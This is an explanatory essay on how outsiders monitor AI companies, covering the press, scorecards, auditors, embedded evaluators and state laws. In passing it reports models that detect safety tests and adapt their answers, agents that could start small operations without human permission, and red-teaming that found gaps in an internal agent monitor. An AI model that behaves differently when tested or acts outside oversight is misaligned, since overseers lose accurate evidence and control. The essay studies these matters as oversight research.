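In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017), the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales described what they called *amoral drift*, in which a company can lose its principles even if most of its owners share them.

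Suppose a company is worth $10 billion when its managers are careful and would be worth $12 billion if they cared only about profit. A bidder who plans to run it only for profit offers $11 billion. A shareholder with 0.01% of the shares gains $100,000 by selling, and knows that their choice will almost certainly not affect the outcome. Nearly everyone therefore sells, even though many would have voted to keep the company careful.

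The Harvard Law Review's *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025) applies this idea to OpenAI and Anthropic, and gives reasons to doubt that their unusual structures can withstand the pressure for profit. A hostile takeover is unlikely at either company. At Anthropic, for instance, the founders will keep a majority of the votes on general matters. But an AI company also depends on scarce researchers, who can leave, and on enormous amounts of computing, which suppliers can refuse to provide. OpenAI's staff did not need voting power to reverse the board's decision. Anthropic can't ignore what investors want either, because it has to pay for the computing it has promised to buy.

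OpenAI's removal of the limit on investors' earnings and Anthropic's 2026 policy revision both fit the theory. Anthropic's refusal to loosen its safeguards for the Pentagon is evidence against it, since the company lost a government contract by refusing. The theory is hard to disprove because nearly every change that saves money looks like drift, even when it reflects something the company has learned. The evidence against it would be stronger if one of these companies gave up a large, lasting source of profit to keep a promise that no customer cared about.

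### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), each company should have four layers: internal controls on its most powerful models, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives their reports.

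Some of the accord's wording is vague. The text quoted in Free Press Journal's *President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (2026) requires the companies to have "robust internal controls" for areas such as cybersecurity and chemical threats, but "robust" could mean almost anything. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and would profit from stricter rules, but the accord does leave these points undefined.

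The accord originally had no dates. On 3 December the companies and the government's AI task force agreed on several deadlines, which make some of the promises much easier to check. Stan (2026) lists the deadlines in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Promise | Deadline | Can outsiders see a breach? |
|---|---|---|
| Form an internal safety team | 31 December 2026 | Only if the company describes the team |
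| Hire an external auditor | 31 December 2026 | Yes, if the company or the auditor announces it |
| Announce a timetable for technical controls | 31 December 2026 | Yes |
| Have minimum internal standards in place | 31 January 2027 | Only if the company publishes them |
| Aim to hold a board committee review | 31 January 2027 | Hardly, since a company can miss the date and still have aimed for it |

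The phrase "will aim to" comes from the White House's statement, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Even so, the deadlines improve on 2023, when companies could say indefinitely that they were working on it.

The accord has no stated penalty. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. The accord does mention possible future laws, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reads this as preserving the option of a tougher regime. The threat of a law can discipline companies, but only if they believe it. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president had just praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The task force has sounded sterner. *Super Intelligence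 Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes its warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

The Federal Trade Commission could enforce parts of the accord without a new law. It can sue companies that deceive consumers, and has done so when companies broke their own privacy policies. Its chairman is one of the task force's leaders (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The commission would have a plausible case against a company that falsely announced it had hired an independent auditor, but a much weaker one against a company whose controls were merely less robust than they should have been.

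The accord leaves much to the companies, as OpenAI's conduct after signing shows. Koch and two co-authors report that two days after signing, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, including one who had been a point of contact for an outside evaluator. OpenAI said the researchers had mishandled sensitive information, which they dispute. Even if that dispute were settled, nobody could say whether the dismissals were compatible with the accord, because it has no rule on what employees may tell an evaluator.

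The auditors have no deadline, and the accord has them report to a committee of the company's own board. An auditor could find a serious fault, and the company could dispute it for months, without customers or the people at risk ever hearing of it.

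## Monitoring by the press, users, researchers and investors

Journalists, users, independent researchers and investors can warn the public, unlike an auditor who reports only to a company's board, and they can often investigate without the company's permission. If they raise the chance that the invented company's flaw is discovered, p, from 0.15 to 0.5, the expected loss from launching with the flaw rises from $30 million to $100 million. That is more than the $40 million cost of the fix, so the company fixes the flaw, even if its managers care no more about their users than before.

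Several monitors together can have a much better chance of finding a flaw than any one of them alone. If four monitors each have a 16 per cent chance of finding it and work independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.84⁴, or about 50 per cent. Real monitors often rely on the same leak, so they tend to succeed or fail together, and an extra one helps less than it would if they worked independently.

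### What a monitor needs

A monitor needs access to the evidence, the competence to understand it, a motive to look and a way to penalize the company. A monitor who lacks any of these does little to deter misconduct.

| Monitor | Access | Competence | Motive | Way to impose a cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press | Leaks, court files, interviews | Good with documents, weaker on technical tests | Readers and careers | Publicity that moves customers and legislators |
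| Users | The product in daily use | Good at obvious faults, poor at rare or subtle ones | Their own safety and money | Leaving, complaining, suing |
| Researchers | Released models | High | Publications, concern about harm | Publishing, usually with the help of the press |
| Investors | Accounts, filings, meetings with managers | High on finance, mixed on AI | The value of their shares | Selling, voting, withholding money |

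Users collectively see a lot of the evidence, but each sees only a tiny part of it. If 500 million people each have ten conversations a week with a chatbot that fails dangerously once in a million conversations, there will be about 5,000 dangerous failures a week. Hardly anyone will see two of them, so the victims may mistake a pattern for bad luck unless somebody collects their complaints.

Outsiders have a weak motive to monitor companies because most of the benefit goes to other people. An investigation that makes the invented company fix its flaw spares society $500 million of harm. But if the investigation costs a newspaper $300,000 and brings in $50,000 of new subscriptions, the newspaper loses $250,000. If the company fixes the flaw in advance because it fears the press, the newspaper has no story.

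### A model of the media as a soft regulator

Publicity has changed the conduct of technology companies, and *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives several examples. In 2024 Google improved its AI search answers after a user's viral post showed that they recommended glue to keep cheese on a pizza. Apple apologised and began asking for users' consent after the Guardian reported that contractors were listening to private Siri recordings. After Vox published contract clauses that stopped departing OpenAI employees from criticising the company, OpenAI dropped them. These are all cases where publicity worked, so they can't show how often it does.

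Correia da Fonseca and colleagues built a game to find out when monitoring by the media should work. Developers choose whether to make a safe or unsafe product, and users choose whether to adopt it. Some users always adopt and some never do. Others follow free media that guess at random, or pay for media that investigate and correctly identify a product as safe or unsafe with probability q.

Suppose a developer gains b = 100 when a user adopts its product, making the product safe costs c = 40, and q = 0.9. The developer's average profit then depends on the type of user it meets.

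| User | Profit from a safe product | Profit from an unsafe product |
|---|---|---|
| Always adopts | 60 | 100 |
| Never adopts | −40 | 0 |
| Follows random media | 10 | 50 |
| Follows accurate media | 50 | 10 |

Only the users who follow accurate media make safety profitable. With them, a safe product earns qb − c and an unsafe one earns (1 − q)b, a difference of (2q − 1)b − c. With every other type of user, the safe developer is simply worse off by c. If a share x of users follow accurate media, safe development therefore pays when

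x(2q − 1)b > c.

With b = 100 and c = 40, the media must be right more than 70 per cent of the time if all users follow them, and about 83 per cent of the time if 60 per cent do. If fewer than 40 per cent follow them, even perfect reporting is not enough.

The factor 2q − 1 appears because mistakes hurt careful developers too. At q = 0.9, an unsafe developer loses 90 per cent of the readers, but a safe one still loses 10 per cent to false alarms. If a newspaper condemned every AI product, safe and unsafe developers would be hurt equally, so its coverage would give companies no reason to be careful.

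### Why readers stop paying

Safe development can undermine the monitoring that produced it. Suppose a safe product is worth $40 to a user, an unsafe one costs the user $80, and an accurate report costs $5. These figures have the same proportions as those in one of Correia da Fonseca and colleagues' simulations, again with q = 0.9.

If a fifth of products are unsafe, a report saves its reader an average of 0.2 × 0.9 × $80 = $14.40. False alarms about safe products cost the reader 0.8 × 0.1 × $40 = $3.20. After paying $5 for the report, the reader is $6.20 better off than someone who adopts everything. But if only a tenth of products are unsafe, the reader is $1.40 worse off. The report is worth its price only if more than about 12 per cent of products are unsafe.

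Users then adopt products without checking, developers start to cut safety, and reports become worth buying again. The simulated population repeated this cycle if half the developers were careful at the start. If only 45 per cent were, it collapsed into a state where nobody made safe products and nobody adopted any. With slightly different costs, about 39 per cent of the starting points tested led to this collapse. In smaller simulated populations, where individuals sometimes try a new strategy at random, users and developers could escape the collapsed state.

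The model considers only harm to the user. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues acknowledge this omission, which is a serious limitation because readers have much less reason to pay for news about a product that hurts only strangers. The model also leaves out biased reporting and users who hear from several sources at once. Real readers may be more loyal than those in the model, since people subscribe to newspapers for many reasons besides choosing a chatbot.

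### Adding regulators to the model

*Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025), a companion study by many of the same researchers, adds regulators and lets commentators decide whether to investigate. A commentator who doesn't investigate can still guess. Investigating is worthwhile when its cost is less than the product of the share of users who follow commentators, the chance that a guess would be wrong, and the total value of being right instead of wrong.

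For example, suppose a correct report improves a commentator's reputation by $100,000, a wrong one damages it by $20,000, and guesses are wrong half the time. If all users follow commentators, investigating is worth $60,000 more than guessing. If only half of them do, it is worth $30,000 more, and a commentator will guess if an investigation costs $50,000.

In Balabanova and colleagues' model, when commentators investigate developers, developers become careful and regulators stop checking them. They conclude that media can substitute for formal regulation, but this depends on their assumption that an investigation always reaches the right answer. Under that assumption, no one who follows the commentators adopts an unsafe product, so a regulator who pays for inspections never catches anyone. Relying on this conclusion would be risky where the victims are bystanders.

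When commentators investigate regulators instead, the press and the regulator need each other. Users adopt AI if they hear that the regulator is doing its job, which gives the regulator a reason to do it. In both versions, the arrangement can fail if investigations are expensive. Laws that force companies and regulators to publish more would make them cheaper.

### Who uncovers corporate fraud

These models assume that the press can find misconduct if it pays enough. To learn who finds it in practice, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. For each case, they searched hundreds of news articles for the person or organisation that first brought it to light.

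Employees uncovered 17 per cent of the cases, and journalists and industry regulators 13 per cent each. Auditors and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator of financial markets, were responsible for looking but found fewer, 10 per cent and 7 per cent respectively. Shareholders found only 3 per cent.

Journalists did better with large frauds, and their share rises to 24 per cent when cases are weighted by the resulting fines and settlements. Dyck and colleagues credit the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal with exposing Enron, although the press credited Sherron Watkins, an Enron executive. They also found that journalists who broke a fraud story were more likely than colleagues at the same publication to get a better job. A reporter therefore has good reason to investigate OpenAI, but less reason to investigate a small company that sells screening software to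 landlords.

Many frauds are never discovered. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimated how many by using the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen. About a fifth of large listed companies were its clients. After the Enron scandal, these clients had to find new auditors, and journalists and investors examined the companies with unusual suspicion.

Suppose this scrutiny exposed earlier fraud at 6 per cent of Andersen's former clients, while ordinary scrutiny exposed it at 2 per cent of other companies. If fraud had been equally common in both groups, ordinary scrutiny would catch at most a third of it, since even suspicious auditors miss some. The real data also gave a best estimate of one third, with a range from 24 to 45 per cent. Dyck and colleagues estimate that about one large listed company in ten commits securities fraud in an average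 year. Nearly all these cases ended in settlements, so "fraud" here means alleged fraud.

At p = 1/3, the hypothetical company's expected loss would be about $67 million, and it would fix the flaw. But a skipped safety test is probably harder to discover than false accounts. Listed companies must publish audited accounts, and specialist lawyers look for fraud whenever a share price plunges, while few people routinely look for skipped safety tests.

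### The Gender Shades audit

Outside researchers can change an AI product without the company's help. In the 2018 Gender Shades study, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial products that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. They used pictures of members of parliament, balanced by gender and skin tone. All three products did worst on darker-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru sent their results to the companies in December 2017 and published them, with the companies' names, two months later.

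*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies that the first study had not named. The gap in this table is the error rate for darker-skinned women minus the error rate for the group on which the product did best.

| Company | Overall error, 2017 | Overall error, 2018 | Gap, 2017 | Gap, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
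| Face++ | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| IBM | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Amazon (not named) | – | 8.7% | – | 31.4 points |
| Kairos (not named) | – | 6.6% | – | 22.5 points |

The audit very probably caused some of this improvement. All three companies released new versions within about seven months of receiving the results, and IBM and Microsoft both referred to the audit when they did. Naming several rivals together may have helped, since none would want to be the only one left with a biased product. The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker evidence, because nobody had measured their products in 2017 and they may have been improving too.

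Public pressure also led IBM to diversify its training data improperly, by collecting photographs from the website Flickr of people who had not agreed to appear in a facial-recognition dataset. Better results on one task also don't make a whole technology fair. A 2019 federal study found that some face-matching programs produced 10 to 100 times as many false matches for Asian and African American faces as for white ones.

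In November 2025 the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, reported that Kumma, a talking teddy bear that used an OpenAI model, had told its testers where to find knives and had discussed sexual fetishes. The testers needed only to buy the toy and talk to it to find this out. Kumma's maker, FoloToy, suspended sales, and OpenAI cut off the company's access.

AIAIAI.FYI's *AI safety*, a news feed, reports that in December 2026 Amazon began to require approval for AI toys and removed most unapproved chatbot toys for children. Consumer groups may have contributed to this change, but Amazon also has reason to avoid lawsuits over children's toys.

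### What investors can and can't do

Investors rarely discover misconduct, but they punish it quickly once they learn of it. In the fraud cases that Dyck and colleagues studied, share prices fell by an average of about 20 per cent in the two days around the revelation. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, have a strong motive to look for bad news. They can't bet against OpenAI or Anthropic in the public market until the companies list.

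Investors care mainly about harm that reduces profits. A Meta shareholder who had read the estimate that scam advertisements earned the company more than it was likely to be fined would have had a financial reason to keep quiet. Giving investors more information can even make conduct worse, if they learn that a careful company is giving up profit.

A fund that owns shares in many companies also loses money when one of them harms the others. Suppose it owns 5 per cent of the invented company and 5 per cent of every other listed company. At p = 0.15, skipping the fix earns the invented company $10 million on average, and the fund's share is $500,000. If $100 million of the $500 million in harm falls on other listed companies, the fund loses $5 million, so it should vote for the fix. But it would first have to learn about the flaw, and it would still have no financial reason to consider the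 other $400 million in harm.

### Public scorecards

Most customers and investors have no time to read safety documents, so several organisations summarise them in scorecards. The best known is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public material and a voluntary company survey. The institute says it wants to counteract competitive pressure by making safety practices easy to compare.

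| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C |
| Meta | D | D+ |
| Z.ai | D | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− |
| xAI | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F |

A scorecard can penalize carelessness before anyone gets hurt. If skipping the fix were certain to lower the invented company's grade at once, the company would pay for the fix as long as the lower grade cost it more than $40 million. A company with $10 billion in profitable annual sales could lose that much if well under 1 per cent of its customers left. But the experts who award the grades would have to know about the skipped fix, and they usually see only what a company publishes or tells them.

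So far the grades don't seem to have put much pressure on the companies. Of the eight that appear in both editions, only one improved, while four got worse. The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause development if their models became too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) pointed out that governments had not yet replaced those promises with anything durable. The companies might have retreated further without the index, but we can't observe that.

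A company can also improve its grade without becoming safer. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, argues that a sign of good conduct is informative only if it reliably accompanies good conduct, and that rewarding the sign can make it unreliable. For instance, publishing a safety policy is so easy that it reveals little about a company.

Companies find it harder to score well just by publishing documents when a scorecard tests how their models behave. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) describes one such scorecard, which found large differences in how models behave when they act on their own, with open-weight models doing worst. But these tests may be less reliable for newer models. According to AIAIAI.FYI, OpenAI says that its newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers.

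### Dependence on access and money

Monitors often depend on the companies they watch for access. Buolamwini and Gebru could test facial-analysis software because the companies sold access to it. A company's terms of service can forbid such tests, and American researchers who break those terms may worry about prosecution under computer-crime law. Legal protection for honest research would place little burden on companies if it excluded people who steal data or damage systems.

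Researchers can see more if a company gives them internal access, but the company may then want a say over what they publish. Suppose a researcher with access has a 50 per cent chance of finding a flaw, and the company blocks publication of 60 per cent of such findings. The public then has a 20 per cent chance (0.5 × 0.4) of hearing about the flaw. An outsider who has only a 25 per cent chance of finding it but is free to publish would be the better monitor. The researcher with access could still do more good if the company fixed the flaw quietly.

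News organisations have conflicts of interest as well. Several large publishers sell articles to AI companies as training data, while The New York Times sued OpenAI in 2023 for using its articles without permission. A publisher can therefore have a financial reason to cover an AI company too favourably or too harshly. Many publishers also depend on Google for readers, as the Turkish news sites did.

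Funders outside the industry can have their own aims. The Future of Life Institute launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation in February 2026, five months before it published failing grades for three companies. Bad grades help its case that companies can't regulate themselves. This doesn't make the grades wrong, and the institute publishes its evidence so that others can check them. The institute also supported both media models, although the conclusion that journalists could do some of a regulator's work does little to support a campaign for new laws.

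## Auditors, evaluators and regulators

Most outside monitors will never see the invented company's failed tests, which are kept in its files. Auditors, evaluators and regulators can read those files if the company allows it or the law gives them the right.

An *audit* checks a company's conduct or claims against a stated standard. An *evaluation* measures what a model does or how well a company's safeguards work, and doesn't need a fixed standard. In an *inspection*, officials examine the company, which can't lawfully refuse them. At the invented company, an auditor would check whether the engineers had run every test that company policy requires. An evaluator would run new tests on the model, and an inspector would demand the engineers' test records.

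Evaluators used to receive most models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests this late could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Tests of a finished model also don't show how well the company monitors what the model does in-house. But evaluators who need the company's permission to work inside it, or who need its money, have a reason to please it.

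### Who pays the auditor

Companies usually choose and pay their own auditors, so the deterrence condition applies to the auditor too. Suppose the invented company's auditor makes a profit of $1 million a year from the contract and will lose the remaining five years of it if it reports the flaw. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, those five years of profit are worth about $3.8 million today. If exposure would cost the auditor $20 million in business from other clients, silence is more profitable unless the chance of exposure is above 19 per cent. An auditor who doesn't intend to hide anything can still misjudge the evidence, because people tend to interpret evidence in favour of the side that hired them.

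American law reduced this conflict for financial audits after the Enron scandal. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit and created a board that inspects auditors' work. But listed companies still pay their auditors.

### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a more thorough reform in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. The Indian state of Gujarat already required many industrial plants to submit a yearly pollution audit, but each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Working with the state's pollution regulator, the researchers randomly split 473 plants into two groups for two years. One group kept the usual system.

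In the other group, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Technicians repeated the auditors' measurements at some of the plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, but repeat measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit, where an auditor would put them to satisfy both the client and the regulator. Under the new system, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report an illegal reading as legal. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so the reform didn't work just by bringing in more honest people.

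The plants' pollution also fell by about 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other group, mostly because the worst polluters cut back. This is unusually strong evidence that better monitoring changes conduct as well as paperwork. But the researchers introduced most of the changes together, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

The reform would have a similar effect on the invented company's auditor. If someone other than the company assigned and paid the auditor, it would no longer gain $3.8 million by staying silent, and even a small chance of a repeat check would be enough to keep it honest.

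### What carries over to AI

The lessons about choosing and paying auditors should carry over well, because they depend on the auditor's motives, not on what the auditor measures. AI developers could pay into a fund that hires evaluators and assigns them. Repeat checks would also work for plain facts, such as whether the invented company ran a test before launch and reported the result correctly.

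Safety is harder to measure than smoke. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra worries that talk of "auditing" AI companies is premature. Companies don't make standardised claims about risk that an auditor could verify, and nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control. A model may score well only because training taught it to do well on that kind of test. Two competent, honest evaluators could therefore disagree, and repeating the check wouldn't settle who was right.

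Random assignment would also be difficult because only a handful of organisations can examine the most advanced models, and a team may need months to learn how one company works. AI evaluators also have less power than Gujarat's regulator, which could order a plant to close. An evaluator who finds a serious fault can usually only publish it.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman promised the same at OpenAI. So far Anthropic has gone further.

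Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started work. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees have company equipment, desks and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, by the Japanese news site editor 春夏冬 (2026), lists what Anthropic withholds, including customer data, legally privileged material and the internal design of its models, though staff can get approval to share design details that bear on a risk.

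METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's consent. Anthropic can require redactions within categories set in advance, and it decides whether a passage falls into one of them. METR may tell the public how much access it had.

OpenAI has signed agreements with four organisations, which it names in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (OpenAI, 2026). Their narrower assignments all deal at least partly with *alignment*, or whether a model does what its developers intend.

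| Evaluator at OpenAI | Main subject |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training |

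Under the terms Transluce set out in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (2026), its staff get six weeks of access to a handful of models and the models' written reasoning. OpenAI uses at least one of these models only internally. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for further access, and Transluce will publish which requests OpenAI refused. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

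Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, according to its announcement, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI won't confirm something, Apollo can say so.

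NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than what Altman had offered. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks OpenAI has plausibly kept to its September accord with the White House but not to Altman's stronger pledge. That seems right, though the pilot could expand, and Transluce and OpenAI plan a broader assessment in early 2027.

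Goodfire's role is closer to a contractor's, since its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's work may make the models safer, but the public shouldn't count it as an independent check.

### What redaction leaves out

The most worrying of OpenAI's terms bars Transluce from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If serious problems arise long before release, as Apollo argues, these are the models the public most needs to hear about. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody with influence over the company will read them, but customers can't respond to a fault by leaving if only the committee knows about it.

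Anthropic's redactions have also been extensive. In a document published in August, it said that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR, which had read the private version, calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. A reader of the public version could easily have thought the number was much smaller.

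METR then made its own assessment. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. For this assessment, Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public, a wider right than the one it had announced in October. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. This is a respectable reason, because such information could make the race more dangerous, but readers still have to take METR's judgement largely on trust.

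METR's right to announce that there were redactions is therefore valuable. When a company withholds test results, outsiders often can't tell whether those results exist. If an evaluator can say "we saw evidence on this point, and the company removed it", readers know that evidence was withheld and can draw their own conclusions.

Evaluators lacked some of this protection earlier in 2026. METR studied the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company could withdraw without anyone announcing it, so readers could not have known whether a fifth company had taken part and left. None of the four could veto the report, however, and METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concluded that the companies' agents plausibly could have started small operations without human knowledge or permission, although not ones that would have been hard to shut down.

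### Pay, shared funders and social ties

Evaluators disagree about whether to take companies' money. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but it does accept access to the companies' models and free use of them (*How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*). Transluce takes no payment for its pilot, and OpenAI covers only the computing, equipment and workspace. Apollo generally asks for the market rate. *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (Apollo Research, 2025) rules out fees that depend on the result and excludes staff with a financial interest in the company concerned.

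An evaluator whose fee doesn't depend on the result still hopes for the next contract. One that refuses the fee has a similar problem, because it still needs the company to grant it access again. METR acknowledged in its report on the four companies that its work relies on good relationships with companies, and that this affected how hard it pushed back on redactions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, but it stands by its conclusions.

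Anthropic's agreement with the consulting firm Accenture is closer to the old system in Gujarat. Each expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, even though it says pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses use Claude, so a damning report could reduce its income from both evaluation and that work. Anthropic's definition of independence excludes evaluators who depend on it financially. Accenture is large enough not to depend on Anthropic, but its evaluation team might. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December how governments could support evaluators, including through funding.

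Some critics think METR isn't independent either. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, gets most of its money from people who have invested in Anthropic. It financed a programme at the research institute RAND that gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects, without proof, that the money was always going to reach METR. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies.

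*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports another tie, between OpenAI and a lead outside investigator of the Hugging Face break-in. The investigator is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended, and that METR takes no funding from the leading AI companies. People in the industry also say that the research community has always been small, and that former employees are well placed to judge the models.

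These replies answer a charge of corruption better than a charge of bias, because friends can be honest with each other and still give each other the benefit of the doubt. But a rule against all social ties would exclude many of the people who understand the models best.

METR's published work is some evidence that it doesn't just please the companies it reviews. In October it reviewed an Anthropic report that had rated the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models "low". Anthropic had the right to block the review but didn't use it. According to 春夏冬, METR agreed with the rating but attributed it mainly to the limits of the models' abilities, not to Anthropic's safeguards. It added that Anthropic's methods might not have detected a high risk.

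Evaluation can change conduct as well. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent three weeks testing the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) reported that the system did not cover reinforcement learning runs when the testing began. OpenAI now monitors every such run for its most capable models. The exercise identified this specific gap, although OpenAI might have closed it anyway.

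We can't know what METR would have published if it had been less worried about losing access. A second evaluator with different funders could repeat a sample of its work, as the technicians did in Gujarat. Anthropic hopes eventually to have several evaluators with METR's level of access, which would make this possible. For now, no law requires Anthropic or OpenAI to give any evaluator access again.

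### What state laws add

Three states have passed binding laws for large developers of the most advanced AI models. The California and New York laws impose their main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

California's SB 53 requires developers to follow their published safety frameworks. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. In addition, they must regularly send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, which public reports often leave out.

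New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. It also requires developers to publish a framework, but gives them only 72 hours to report a critical incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A state office will oversee the developers.

Illinois's SB 315, a similar law, takes effect at the same time. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

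The state fines are small relative to a large company's revenue. California can fine a developer up to $1 million, and New York can fine one up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. A company with $10 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million in less than an hour. The European Union, by contrast, can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide revenue, which for the same company would be $300 million.

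A $1 million fine would not change the invented company's launch decision. When p is 0.15, the fine adds only $150,000 to the $30 million expected loss from launching with the flaw. The total is still less than the $40 million cost of the fix, so the company skips it. If a yearly audit raised p to 0.25, the expected loss would be about $50 million and the company would fix the flaw. These laws can therefore do more good by exposing misconduct than by punishing it.

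That benefit depends on who learns of the misconduct. California keeps incident reports out of public records and publishes only anonymised summaries. This may encourage companies to report frankly, but it means customers can't respond. If only the state learns of a violation, the company may face a $1 million fine instead of a $200 million loss.

The definitions also leave gaps. Most of California's categories of critical incident involve death, injury or a catastrophe. One covers a model that deceives its developer, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A false tip to the police would almost certainly not count as a critical incident.

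Requiring audits doesn't make auditors report honestly. The audits in Gujarat were also compulsory, and most of the plants that broke the particulate limit still passed. The Illinois law will work better if auditors don't depend on the developers for their next contract and somebody checks a sample of their work.

### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture, which David Sacks saw in Amodei's plan, can affect a regulator as well as a law. The economist George Stigler gave the classic account in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). A small industry has much more reason to influence a rule than the public does. Suppose a weak safety rule saves five AI companies $40 million each and costs 200 million people $3 each. The public loses $600 million and the companies gain only $200 million. But each company can afford lobbyists to protect its $40 million, while $3 is too little for anyone to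 spend a day opposing the rule.

AI companies can capture officials without bribing them. A White House official told Curi that the companies have the most expertise in AI. This is true, and officials without their own expertise will tend to see the risks as the companies describe them.

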